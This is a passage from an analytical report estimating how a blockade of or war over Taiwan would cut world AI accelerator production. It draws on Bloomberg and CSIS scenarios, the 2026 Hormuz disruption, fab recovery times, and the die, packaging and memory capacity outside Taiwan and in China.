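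Higher prices for closed models would give more people a reason to switch to open-weight ones. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes Chinese open-weight models as a cheaper alternative that appeals to companies worried about their AI bills. It cites Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Thompson noted in Stratechery that DeepSeek's earlier releases had already helped push down the price of access to AI models in America and China. If a shortage pushed prices up again, developers of closed models would have to compete with open-weight models that were already in circulation.

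Chinese open-weight developers also have practice working with too few chips. DeepSeek used unusually careful engineering to build models that could compete with leading American ones, and Thompson thinks it is reasonable to credit the export controls for some of that effort. This advantage may not last long, because DeepSeek publishes its methods, and closed developers can copy them and apply them to much larger fleets of chips.

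In a shortage, a company that runs an open-weight model on its own accelerators would give up the high rent it could charge someone else for them. It might still keep them for its own staff, but a cloud provider would charge the market price whether the model's weights were open or closed. Most people who use open-weight models through a cloud service would therefore pay more too. Ordinary users couldn't run the largest models themselves, because those models need far more hardware than they own.

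New open-weight releases could become rarer. Training still takes accelerators, as DeepSeek's delay showed, and a developer that had used scarce compute to train a model might prefer to sell access rather than release the weights. Beijing might also decide in wartime that its best models were too valuable to publish. Western governments might discourage the use of Chinese models or restrict the release of dangerous models at home. Hendrycks and colleagues already want an international agreement against releasing any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

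The arguments for each kind of developer mostly apply to different activities. Open-weight models have the advantage in keeping existing AI available, and closed developers have it in training better models. In a long shortage, closed developers would therefore most likely pull further ahead at the frontier, while open-weight models took over more of the routine work that doesn't need the best model. Intelligence Rising doesn't test this, because its teams play large companies and governments, and its designers found the rise of open-weight developers difficult to model.

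### Facts that would decide the two disputes

Whether America or China would lose more depends mostly on how fast each could increase accelerator production without Taiwan, counting only chips that it could package and supply with memory. Rapid growth in China and stalled packaging in America would support the view of Hendrycks and colleagues. The forum post's view would be more plausible if Chinese output stayed small, especially if much of China's present compute turned out to come from Nvidia chips that it could no longer buy. Each country's stock of accelerators when the blockade began would determine how long America's head start lasted, and a settlement that gave China access to Taiwan's plants could end that advantage.

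Whether closed or open-weight developers would lose more depends on who controls the accelerators already in use, and whether contracts or a government would let closed developers keep them. It also depends on how much useful work open-weight models can do on machines their users own. If they can do most of what people want from AI, open-weight models could gain users even in a very long shortage. If users keep needing the newest models, the advantage would go to whoever could still train them. Open-weight developers would then need both the chips to train new models and a reason to keep giving them away.

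## Would a blockade stop Taiwan's chip output for years?

AI development would stall only if Taiwan's chips were unavailable for several years. A much shorter blockade could still cause a loss that long if it ended with the fabs destroyed or under Chinese control. Most published work estimates a blockade's effects while it lasts, and contains much less about how quickly production would return.

### Bloomberg's blockade and war scenarios

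In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics described five ways relations between China and Taiwan could develop over the next five years: a war involving the United States, a blockade, rising tension, no change, and reconciliation. It estimated how each would affect economic output through chip supply, trade and financial markets.

In the blockade scenario, stocks of chips outside Taiwan run out within weeks. The United States and China put 50% tariffs on each other's goods, and China and America's allies put 25% tariffs on each other's. In the war scenario, trade between the United States and China stops entirely, and ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia lose capacity. China also halts its chip exports, which removes 32% of the world's capacity for older kinds of chip.

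| Change in the first year | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics, such as smartphones | −60% | −75% (outside China) |
| Output of other goods that use chips, such as cars | −30% | −65% (outside China) |
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| US GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| China's GDP | −8.9% | −11% |
| Taiwan's GDP | −12.5% | −40% |

The economists estimate that a war would reduce world output by about $10.6 trillion. Their figure assumes that Taiwan would lose 40% of its output, based on losses in other modern wars.

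The chip figures are based on the assumption that output in industries that use chips falls in proportion to the chip supply. Taiwan makes 62% of the most advanced logic chips, so under this assumption a blockade would cut the output of advanced electronics by about 60%. This could overstate the loss, because companies with stockpiles could keep working for a while, or understate it, because a carmaker can't finish a car if it lacks even one essential chip. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would reduce world output by more than 15% if every industry that depends on chips stopped completely. The assumption understates the loss for accelerators, which also depend on Taiwan's packaging.

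Both scenarios last a year only to keep the calculations simple and comparable. The economists think a war might last a few months. They expect a full blockade to be "either broken or pulled down much sooner" than a year, because it would do great economic damage and carry a high risk of war.

That is a reasonable guess about the blockade, but chip supplies might not resume when it ends. A blockade could also end because Taiwan surrendered or China invaded. Foreign buyers might then wait years for Taiwanese chips, even though ships were moving again.

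### What the CSIS war games found

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) reports on 26 war games run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The games simulated a blockade beginning in 2028 to estimate how much cargo would reach Taiwan and how well the island could manage on it.

China could choose from four levels of force. Its coast guard and maritime militia could board merchant ships without firing. It could use submarines and mines, attack ships and their escorts openly, or fight a wider war that included strikes on Taiwan and American forces. Taiwan could defend only the waters close to its coast or fight further out. The United States could join the fighting only around the island or also attack Chinese forces elsewhere, including on the mainland.

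The designers fixed each side's level of force in 21 of the 26 games and let the players escalate or back down in the other five. Each turn covered a week, and the games lasted up to 20 weeks when force levels were fixed and up to five when they were not. After each turn, computer models calculated how many merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's electricity supply and economy.

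Energy was the island's main weakness, while food was not a problem. Natural gas ran out after about 10 days in every scenario. Without new deliveries, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted 20. The designers calculated that if no cargo arrived at all, electricity production would drop to 20% of its normal level by the ninth week, enough only for emergency services (CSIS, *Report Launch*, 2025). All manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop at that level, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

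Taiwan's actual reserves in spring 2026 were similar. CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge* lists 12 days of gas, 40 days of coal and 140 days of crude oil. The oil would do little to power the fabs, because gas and coal generate 83% of the island's electricity. A Taiwanese public think tank estimates that the island could last more than 40 days without imports if it used all its stockpiles and renewable energy.

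The government could try to protect the fabs by cutting off other users. TSMC uses 9% of Taiwan's electricity. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) concluded from a tabletop exercise that a severe squeeze on gas imports would halve the grid's capacity. TSMC would then need 18% of what was left, which the government could perhaps justify for a while. If only 20% of normal production remained, TSMC would need 45% of it, and hospitals and water pumps would have to compete with the fabs for power. TSMC could use less power by running only its most valuable production lines, but those lines would still need imported chemicals and parts.

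Taiwan fared better in the games where China met armed resistance. Taiwan's own forces could defeat a blockade by China's coast guard and militia. When China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out, China sank 40% of the ships heading for Taiwan. When the United States intervened, convoys usually kept the island supplied. In one such game, electricity production fell to 35% of normal and recovered fully by week 20, but more than a hundred merchant ships, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships were lost.

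Judging by the war games, a tight blockade would probably close most of Taiwan's fabs within about two months, and successful convoys could restore their power within half a year. The games are much less useful for judging a longer loss, because none went beyond 20 weeks and their models tracked fuel and cargo rather than chip production.

An airlift would not keep the fabs running either. Cancian compares it with the airlift during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948–49, when Western aircraft brought in enough food and coal for people to live on, but economic activity stopped. Taiwan has eight times as many people as Berlin had then. Even if China let the planes through, electricity production might fall to 20% of normal, since natural gas is very hard to carry by air. Chips are light and valuable enough to fly out, but the fabs would not have enough electricity to make many.

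Past blockades give mixed evidence on how long one of Taiwan might last. The American blockade of Cuba in 1962 ended within a month, after the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles. The Union's blockade of the Confederacy and Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War lasted for years. China might also be willing to maintain a blockade that long. Taiwan's fabs would run out of power long before its people ran out of food.

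### What the closure of Hormuz did to Taiwan's supplies

Taiwan's chipmakers faced a smaller version of this problem in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, Iran struck gas plants in the Gulf and severely disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026) reports that Qatar supplied 34% of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas (LNG) in 2025, enough to generate about 16% of the island's electricity.

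Qatar had also supplied about 86% of Taiwan's helium, which fabs use for cooling and detecting leaks, and which has no good substitute at scale. This dependence had grown quickly. Four years earlier, Qatar supplied 46% of Taiwan's rare-gas imports, which are mostly helium (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

Taiwan avoided a gas shortage by paying more. Sellers redirected cargoes to Taiwan from the United States and Australia, including some meant for Japan and South Korea. Both countries wanted Taiwan to keep making chips, as Simorre points out. Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs expected the state-owned gas importer to face about $6.5 billion in extra oil and gas costs by June or July. In late July, after the conflict had spread to the Red Sea, Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply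 risk*, reported that domestic supply was still stable.

Helium was harder to replace, and its price nearly doubled in some cases. TVBS News reported that members of Taiwan's chip industry association began to run short by the third week of the war. Smaller companies, which often cannot recycle their helium, had the most trouble. TSMC had added recycling equipment after earlier shortages, and the industry's recovery rates reach 80–90%. At those rates, a stock of helium lasts five to ten times as long as it would without recycling.

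In mid-April, TSMC's finance chief said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had safety stocks and suppliers in several regions, and expected no near-term disruption. This proved right for the first few months, at least for the industry as a whole. TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found no measurable effect on chip sales or production after ten weeks. Wang (2026) reports in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* that the United States had become Taiwan's largest source of helium and other noble gases by July.

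So Taiwan's chipmakers can cope with losing their main supplier of an essential material if someone else can deliver it. A blockade of Taiwan itself would keep out American helium and Australian gas along with all other imports. Recycling and safety stocks would still help, but a fab needs many other materials, and running out of any essential one would stop production.

The Hormuz crisis also weakens the argument that a very costly blockade must end quickly, because high costs to the rest of the world did not reopen the strait within weeks. At the end of September, Qatar told buyers in Asia and Europe that some LNG shipments would remain suspended into November and early December, according to The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026). gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026) shows that shipping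 was still disrupted in November, more than eight months after the war began. China, however, would have different reasons to continue or stop a blockade, and would lose far more trade than Iran did.

Taiwan's fabs could take longer to recover from physical damage than from a blocked shipping route, as is the case with Qatar's gas plants. Attacks on the Ras Laffan complex removed about 17% of Qatar's LNG export capacity, and its state energy company expects repairs to take three to five years. Undamaged plants could export again as soon as ships could reach them.

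### How a short stoppage could become a long one

Past natural disasters give some idea of how fast fabs recover. In April 2024, Taiwan had its strongest earthquake in 25 years, but TSMC's fabs kept power and their most important machines survived. The company had its equipment running again in about three days. Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, took about six weeks to return to near-normal production after a winter storm cut off its power in February 2021.

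Physical damage has caused longer stoppages. A fire in March 2021 closed the chipmaker Renesas's fab in Naka, Japan, for about a month, and the fab took roughly three months from the fire to regain full capacity. The same site had suffered much worse damage in the March 2011 earthquake. It restarted that June and was back to its earlier supply level by about the end of September.

After each of these accidents, the rest of the industry was still working and could send engineers and parts. After a blockade, every fab in Taiwan would need them at once. The accidents therefore support Bloomberg Economics' estimate that a restart could take months. But TSMC would have some time to shut its machines down safely before the fuel ran out, which a fire or an earthquake doesn't allow.

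If a blockade lasted six months, the fabs might need another two to six months to restart, and the first new chips would then take about four more months to become finished accelerators. Buyers would wait 12 to 16 months from the start of the blockade for newly made accelerators, or less if TSMC could finish wafers it had stored partway through production. That gap is serious, but much shorter than a long stall in AI would require.

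Missing chemicals and spare parts would have a similar effect. Most of their makers are outside Taiwan and could resume deliveries once ships were able to get through. Recovery would take longer if fighting had also damaged plants or ports in Japan and South Korea.

It is harder to estimate how long a loss of engineers would last. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason warn that the most advanced lithography machines might not work properly for even a day without skilled supervision. Foreign engineers who left for safety could return within weeks of a settlement. Taiwanese engineers who had settled abroad with their families might not return at all, and their replacements would need years to gain the same experience. Yadav and Reason consider an organised evacuation of key staff unlikely, partly because deciding who was irreplaceable would be difficult.

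Damage from fighting could cause anything from a few weeks' delay to the permanent loss of a plant. Workers can repair a broken water pipe or power connection fairly quickly. A missile that hit a cleanroom could destroy machines that take many months to build and install, and contaminate those that survived. If this happened at many fabs, recovery would take years, much like building new fabs elsewhere, because the toolmakers could not replace everything at once. TSMC owns about half of ASML's machines, according to Yadav and Reason, and ASML makes only dozens of its most advanced models each year.

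Taiwan might also disable its own fabs to keep them from China. Yadav and Reason think a threat to blow them up would not be very credible, because the island would be destroying its own economy and China would probably invade anyway. They find selective sabotage more plausible. If Taiwan destroyed the masks, a friendly mask maker could produce new ones within months, because chip designers keep their design files. Wrecking the lithography machines would delay production much longer.

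Finally, if the fabs survived intact but under Chinese control, the length of the loss would depend largely on how long foreign sanctions lasted. Yadav and Reason expect sanctions but doubt that governments could keep them effective for long, because the sanctions would be so costly for everyone. That might be true of general trade sanctions, but controls on advanced chipmaking equipment would probably last longer, since the United States and its allies already keep such equipment from China in peacetime.

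Of these causes, only widespread damage, a permanent loss of staff or a Chinese takeover would likely keep Taiwan's chips from their current buyers for several years. Shortages of power and materials would do so only if the blockade lasted for years.

### How likely are a blockade and an invasion?

In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics considered a total blockade unlikely because it would not guarantee control of Taiwan and could easily lead to war. It also rated the probability of an invasion as low "for now", but rising as China's military grew stronger. It thought rising tension without a major crisis was the most likely of its five scenarios. It gave no percentages, but the play-money traders on Manifold were probably more pessimistic, having put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at around 22%.

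*U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (July 2026), a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, gives reasons to think that China would prefer a blockade to an invasion. Recent Chinese military drills have centred on blockades, with landings added. Taiwan is also better prepared for an invasion than for pressure short of open war, which makes invasion less attractive to Beijing.

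In a 2024 survey of 35 Taiwanese and 52 American experts, which Cancian cites, 89% of the Taiwanese and 64% of the Americans thought Beijing was likely or very likely to use a blockade if it tried to force unification within five years. These percentages are shares of experts, not the probability of a blockade, and the question assumed that China had already decided to use force.

American discussion often focuses on 2027. Admiral Philip Davidson testified to Congress that Xi Jinping had told his military to be ready to act against Taiwan by that year. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said at the CSIS launch in July 2025 that the date had received too much attention. He had been just as worried about the years before it, and thought that estimating exactly how likely a blockade is might not be useful.

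On this evidence, the world is more likely to lose months of chips to a blockade than to lose years of them. But a blockade could also lead to the longer loss by starting a war. In two of the five CSIS games without fixed limits, the fighting escalated until American missiles hit the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hit Guam and Japan. Five games are too few to give a probability, but planners could not safely assume that Taiwan's fabs would survive a blockade.

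## How much accelerator production would survive outside Taiwan and China

If Taiwan's output disappeared for years, buyers outside China would depend on TSMC's foreign plants, Samsung, Intel and the Japanese newcomer Rapidus. Chinese foundries would probably sell most of their accelerators at home. The suppliers outside China could soon make a useful number of processor dies but turn few into finished accelerators, because hardly anyone outside Taiwan can do the advanced packaging in volume.

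### Processor dies

| Plant | Process | Wafers a month | Known customers | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 | 4 nm | 10,000–30,000 | Apple, Nvidia | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 | 3 nm | About 50,000 together with fab 1 | — | Second half of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 3 | 2 nm | — | AMD (planned) | By the end of the decade |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 5 | — | — | — | No date; work began on 4 December 2026 |
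| Intel Fab 52, Arizona | 18A, roughly 2 nm class | About 40,000 | Mostly Intel itself | Since late 2025 |
| Samsung, South Korea | 3–5 nm | Up to about 28,000 | Samsung and others | Now |
| Samsung, Texas | 2 nm | — | Tesla | — |
| Rapidus, Japan | 2 nm | — | — | Planned for 2027 |

TSMC's Arizona site is the only place outside Taiwan that makes dies for Nvidia's main accelerators. Its first fab has produced 4 nm chips in high volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Industrial Info, a market-research company, estimates that the fab makes 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that the site's 4 nm capacity is growing 1.8-fold in 2026, so the upper half of that range is now more likely.

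Accelerators get only part of this output. Apple expects the fab to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. If each were the size of a typical phone processor, about 100 square millimetres, they would use roughly 15,000 wafers a month, perhaps half of what the fab makes. Watch chips are smaller, so the share may be lower.

Fab schedules can change by a year or more, as TSMC's second Arizona fab shows. In December 2022, the company planned to start 3 nm production there in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). It later delayed the start to 2028, then moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, The Tribune reported. TSMC expects its first two Arizona fabs to make over 600,000 wafers a year together when complete. It hopes eventually to make at least 100,000 wafers a month in Arizona but has given no date, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build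 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*.

TSMC's other foreign sites would be little use for making accelerators. Its German fab will make only older types of chips. A second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, is supposed to make 3 nm chips, but Tom's Hardware lists its construction as stalled.

Intel currently has more leading-edge capacity in the United States than TSMC. An Intel executive said in December 2025 that Fab 52 could start more than 10,000 wafers a week. But nearly all of Intel's capacity is already in use. Tan and Zinsner (2026), in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, reported that outside customers provided only $293 million of the foundry division's $5.8 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and that demand for Intel's own processors exceeded supply. Intel also buys some of its silicon from TSMC, so a blockade would leave it short of parts for its own products. To make many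 accelerators, Intel would have to make fewer server processors, which AI data centres also need.

Samsung's position is harder to measure. By Epoch AI's figures, TSMC's rivals together made about a tenth of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025, or 27,000 to 29,000 a month, and most of those were probably Samsung's. Samsung has had trouble with quality. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Arizona Plant Operations Will Reportedly Cost 30% More Than Taiwan Sites* reported in mid-2025 that Samsung's trial yields at 2 nm had only just passed 40%, and that AMD had moved 4 nm orders from Samsung to TSMC's Arizona fab. Samsung's advantage over its rivals is that it alone makes logic chips, HBM and advanced packages in-house. Tesla is the first major customer of its new fab in Texas, according to TechSpot.

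Rapidus has government money and plans to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido from 2027, but it has never made chips in volume. Its chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, wants to process wafers one at a time at every step instead of in batches. This would deliver each chip sooner but use the machines less efficiently, so it suits small urgent orders better than replacing TSMC's output. Rapidus is unlikely to supply many accelerators before 2030.

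### Why a design can't simply move to another foundry

Chip designers work from a process design kit, the files and rules that describe what a foundry's process can make. The transistors, wires and memory cells in one foundry's kit don't match those in another's. To move an Nvidia GPU from TSMC to Intel, engineers would have to lay out the chip again and redesign or license new versions of the circuits that connect it to memory and other chips. They would then have to check that every signal still arrived on time.

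The first wafers made with the new masks would then take months to go through about 5,000 steps. Engineers would often have to correct faults and order more masks before the fab could start to raise the yield.

According to Tan and Zinsner, Intel planned to release a nearly final design kit for its next process, 14A, in October 2026, make small early batches of its own chips in the second half of 2027, and reach high-volume production in 2028. A customer that began serious design work with that kit would probably wait around two years for chips in volume. Customers could move somewhat faster to 18A-P, a version of Intel's current process that was already in early production by July 2026.

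An analyst quoted in Lapedus's *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* believes that Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI are among the companies that have already chosen Intel, but it is unclear whether Intel will make their chips or only package them.

Defects reduce accelerator output more than phone chip output because accelerator dies are much larger. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. On a mature process with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of 1 cm² phone dies and 45% of 8 cm² accelerator dies would have no defects. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, those shares would fall to 74% and 9%. Designers rescue many imperfect dies by switching off the damaged parts, so actual losses are smaller, but a process that is good enough for phones may still waste most of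 an accelerator wafer.

AI could shorten some of this work, particularly layout and checking. TSMC says that using AI to compare machine settings in its fabs has cut the time needed to bring new tools into full production by more than 20%. But wafers would still take months to pass through the fab, and engineers would still have to test real chips.

Moving a design between two TSMC fabs is much easier, because the company uses the same recipes and machine settings at its large sites. Customers still have to test their chips on the new line. AMD tested one generation of server processors on TSMC's Arizona line before announcing plans to make the next generation there (AMD 2026).

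The shared system could also be a weakness. If the Arizona plant depends on engineers, software or masks in Taiwan, a war could reduce its output even though it is thousands of miles away. Tom's Hardware describes the system as centralised control that makes many fabs work like one, and TSMC has published few details.

### Packaging

Nvidia's dies made in Arizona are flown to Taiwan for packaging because all 11 of TSMC's advanced packaging plants are there. This makes commercial sense in peacetime, because dies are so light and valuable that air freight adds little to the price of a GPU, and one cluster of plants can serve every fab. Taiwan and Japan also make most of the substrates used in packaging.

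Two replacement packaging sites are under construction in Arizona. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a $7 billion campus in Peoria, with Apple and Nvidia as its lead customers. Tom's Hardware reports that the first factory there should be finished in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. In June 2026, TSMC signed a ten-year agreement to buy packaging and testing at the campus. TSMC has also begun work on its own packaging plant in Phoenix. One of its executives said in April that the company still aimed to offer CoWoS there before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).

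Neither company has said how many accelerators these plants will package. TSMC's converted display factory in Tainan, only one of its Taiwanese sites, should exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. The Arizona plants will probably start far below that.

Intel could help sooner. It is the only company doing advanced packaging in volume in the United States, at a New Mexico plant that mostly packages Intel's own products. Its EMIB-T method for accelerators connects chips through small silicon bridges set into the substrate instead of one large interposer. Intel is preparing EMIB-T for customers who plan to increase production in 2027. The analyst Lapedus quotes puts its yield at 98%. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028, which is the best available indication of how much Intel expects to be able to package.

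However, a Blackwell GPU couldn't go straight onto Intel's packaging line. The contacts on its dies are arranged for TSMC's interposer, so Nvidia would have to change the package, and perhaps the dies, then test the result for heat and warping. Google's TPUs will have an advantage because Google has been preparing for the switch in peacetime.

The other possibility is South Korea, where Samsung has its own interposer-based packaging and Amkor has plants. DIGITIMES reported in June 2026 that Amkor was considering a trillion-won (roughly $700 million) expansion in Gwangju as its orders from TSMC grew. These lines could package some accelerators in the first year, provided they could get interposers and substrates without Taiwan. Substrates alone might become a serious bottleneck, since Intel already reports shortages.

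Designers could also avoid advanced packaging. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 is a large 4 nm GPU that uses GDDR7 memory, which sits on an ordinary circuit board. The card has less than a quarter of the memory bandwidth of a Blackwell data-centre GPU, so it runs large models more slowly and is a poor choice for training them. But factories in several countries could assemble it, and it would be a sensible use for Arizona wafers left without advanced packaging.

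### Memory

Losing Taiwan would remove only a modest part of the world's HBM supply, since most of it comes from South Korea and Micron would keep its Japanese fabs. Ordinary DRAM would become scarcer too, and Korean companies might have to choose between making HBM and making memory for phones and servers.

South Korea would be at risk in a wider war. Samsung's largest chip complex is in Pyeongtaek, the same city as the biggest American military base overseas. A Chinese attack on the base could cut off the complex's power or drive its workers away even if no missile hit the complex. South Korea also imports nearly all its oil and gas, much of it on ships that normally pass near Taiwan. If the fighting stayed around the island, those ships could take longer routes, and aircraft could carry the finished memory chips, which weigh little for their price.

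American plants won't end this dependence soon. SK hynix is building a $3.87 billion plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, and expects to begin mass production there in the second half of 2028. The plant will stack and package HBM, but the memory dies will still come from Korea.

Newer memory depends on Taiwan in another way. Each HBM stack sits on a base die, which handles communication with the processor. SK hynix makes the base dies for Blackwell's memory itself, but has TSMC make them for HBM4, the type used in Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs. Samsung makes its own. TSMC uses an older process for the base dies, so another foundry could probably take over, but only after a redesign. A blockade might therefore leave the newest accelerators short of memory while older ones still had enough.

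### How long it would take to replace Taiwan

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites an estimate that rivals could catch up with TSMC in 20 months. That could be right about technology, since Intel's 18A process is already in volume production, but adding capacity takes much longer.

TSMC started building its second Arizona fab in December 2022. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the structure was complete in 2025 and that the company was due to begin moving in equipment in the last quarter of 2026. If production starts on time in late 2027, the project will have taken almost five years. So 20 months is plausible for a fab whose building is finished and whose machines are on order, but not for one built from scratch.

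TSMC didn't build as fast as it could have, because it had little reason to hurry before American demand grew. A wartime government could also speed up construction by waiving permits and paying for round-the-clock work. But TSMC's suppliers weren't trying to equip a dozen emergency fabs at once, and the company had help from its Taiwanese engineers. Even with that help, WaferTech, an older TSMC venture in America, took four years to operate normally, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm.

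Replacing TSMC's leading-edge capacity would be expensive but affordable. In 2022, TSMC budgeted about $40 billion for two Arizona fabs making 50,000 wafers a month, or $800,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity. At that rate, replacing the 165,000 wafers a month that TSMC is aiming for at 3 nm, and the roughly 90,000 it is expected to reach at 2 nm by the end of 2026, would cost about $200 billion. The company's current American plan has a similar cost per plant, at $265 billion for 12 fabs and packaging plants, or $22 billion each, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

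Adding 5 nm production, more packaging and wartime prices could double the cost to $400 billion, still far below the "trillions" behind the 15-year estimate from 2022, although that figure covered Taiwan's entire chip industry. TSMC spent nearly $240 billion on capacity over the past ten years. Stratechery notes that the hyperscalers' investment is growing much faster than TSMC's, so money would probably be easier to find than lithography machines or experienced engineers.

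The capacity that a blockade would cut off is also growing. TSMC plans to expand its 2 nm capacity by 70% a year through 2028, from 90,000 wafers a month to about 260,000. Much of the new capacity will be in Taiwan. Once TSMC has built all the fabs it had announced by early 2026, about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix. Until then, a later blockade could remove more chips than an earlier one, even though more plants elsewhere would keep running.

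### A worked example

If a blockade and war removed all of Taiwan's output from the start of 2027, the rest of the world could finish only as many accelerators a year as its processor dies, packaging capacity or memory allowed, whichever limit was lowest. The figures below count every accelerator as a Blackwell GPU with two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They are rough, and many of the inputs for later years are guesses.

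A wafer holds about 64 dies of 800 mm² each. If two-thirds are usable and a few more are lost in packaging, about 40 remain, enough for 20 GPUs with two dies each. Epoch AI estimates that accelerators used 400,000 wafers in 2025, which would equal 8 million GPUs. TSMC is expanding CoWoS capacity by about 80% a year. If GPU output grew at the same rate, it would reach about 14 million in 2026.

| Millions of GPUs a year | 2027 (year 1) | 2029 (year 3) | 2031 (year 5) |
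|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Packaging | 0.7 | 6 | 12 |
| Memory | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| **Finished accelerators** | **0.7** | **6** | **12** |

For dies, the example assumes that accelerators get half of TSMC Arizona's wafers. The site makes 25,000 wafers a month in 2027, 50,000 in 2029 and 75,000 in 2031. Intel and Samsung contribute nothing in 2027 because designers need time to adapt their chips to the two companies' manufacturing processes. In 2029, accelerators get a quarter of the two companies' combined 68,000 wafers a month. By 2031, the combined total is 100,000 a month, including wafers from Rapidus.

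Packaging is the weakest part of the estimate. DIGITIMES forecast that companies other than TSMC would have 28% of CoWoS-type capacity in 2026. If a fifth of that is outside Taiwan and usable at once, it could package around 5% of the 2026 total, or 0.7 million GPUs. For 2029, the example assumes 3 million packages from Intel, the number Google has reportedly booked for 2028; 1.8 million from the Arizona plants (10,000 CoWoS wafers a month, with 15 GPUs on each); and 1 million from Korea. For 2031, it assumes 5 million from Intel, 5.4 million from Arizona, and 2 million from Korea and Japan.

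Memory supply starts at 83% of what 14 million GPUs would need, which is the Korean companies' share of the market. It grows by 20% a year after 2027.

On these assumptions, production falls by 95% in the first year and is still slightly below its 2026 level in the fifth. If output had instead kept growing by 30% a year from 2026, it would have reached 52 million GPUs in 2031, more than four times the 12 million in the example.

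Packaging would still limit production even if the other inputs were much scarcer than assumed. If war halved Korea's HBM output, there would still be enough memory for 6 million GPUs in 2027 and 8 million in 2029, and memory would not become as scarce as packaging until 2031. If Arizona's packaging plants produced nothing until 2030, output in 2029 would drop from 6 million to about 4 million. If nobody could adapt existing dies to Korean or American packaging lines in time, production in the first year could be close to zero.

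The example is most sensitive to when the blockade begins. By 2029, Amkor's and TSMC's Arizona plants should be open and Google should have TPUs that suit Intel's packaging. If the blockade started then and the surviving plants could run without help from Taiwan, the world's supply in the first year could be about 6 million accelerators instead of 0.7 million.

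## What China could produce for itself

China could keep making accelerators without Taiwan because Chinese companies already design the chips, make and package the dies, and produce some of the memory. The scarcest part in China is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whereas a shortage of advanced packaging would limit production elsewhere.

### Processor dies

SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. American export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes on older ones, which takes longer and causes defects. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm-class process before 2030.

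SMIC has more capacity than one would expect from its outdated machines. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives what it calls a conservative estimate of 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own fabs.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but Huawei's designs offer a clue. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator of 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm², and TSMC made many of the dies used in the 910C. For the Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei reduced the dies to about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei was probably trying to improve the yield.

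In one illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. At the same defect rate, about 35% of 400 mm² dies would work, and a wafer would provide enough good dies for about 25 accelerators. Making 1.5 million accelerators would take 60,000 wafers, or about a month of SMIC's estimated 2026 capacity. Phone processors and other companies' accelerators need some of the same production lines, but SMIC could probably make enough dies even at half these yields.

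### Memory

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to make HBM in volume. SemiAnalysis figures used by Epoch AI put its HBM wafer starts at 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A smaller company, XMC, makes perhaps a tenth as much.

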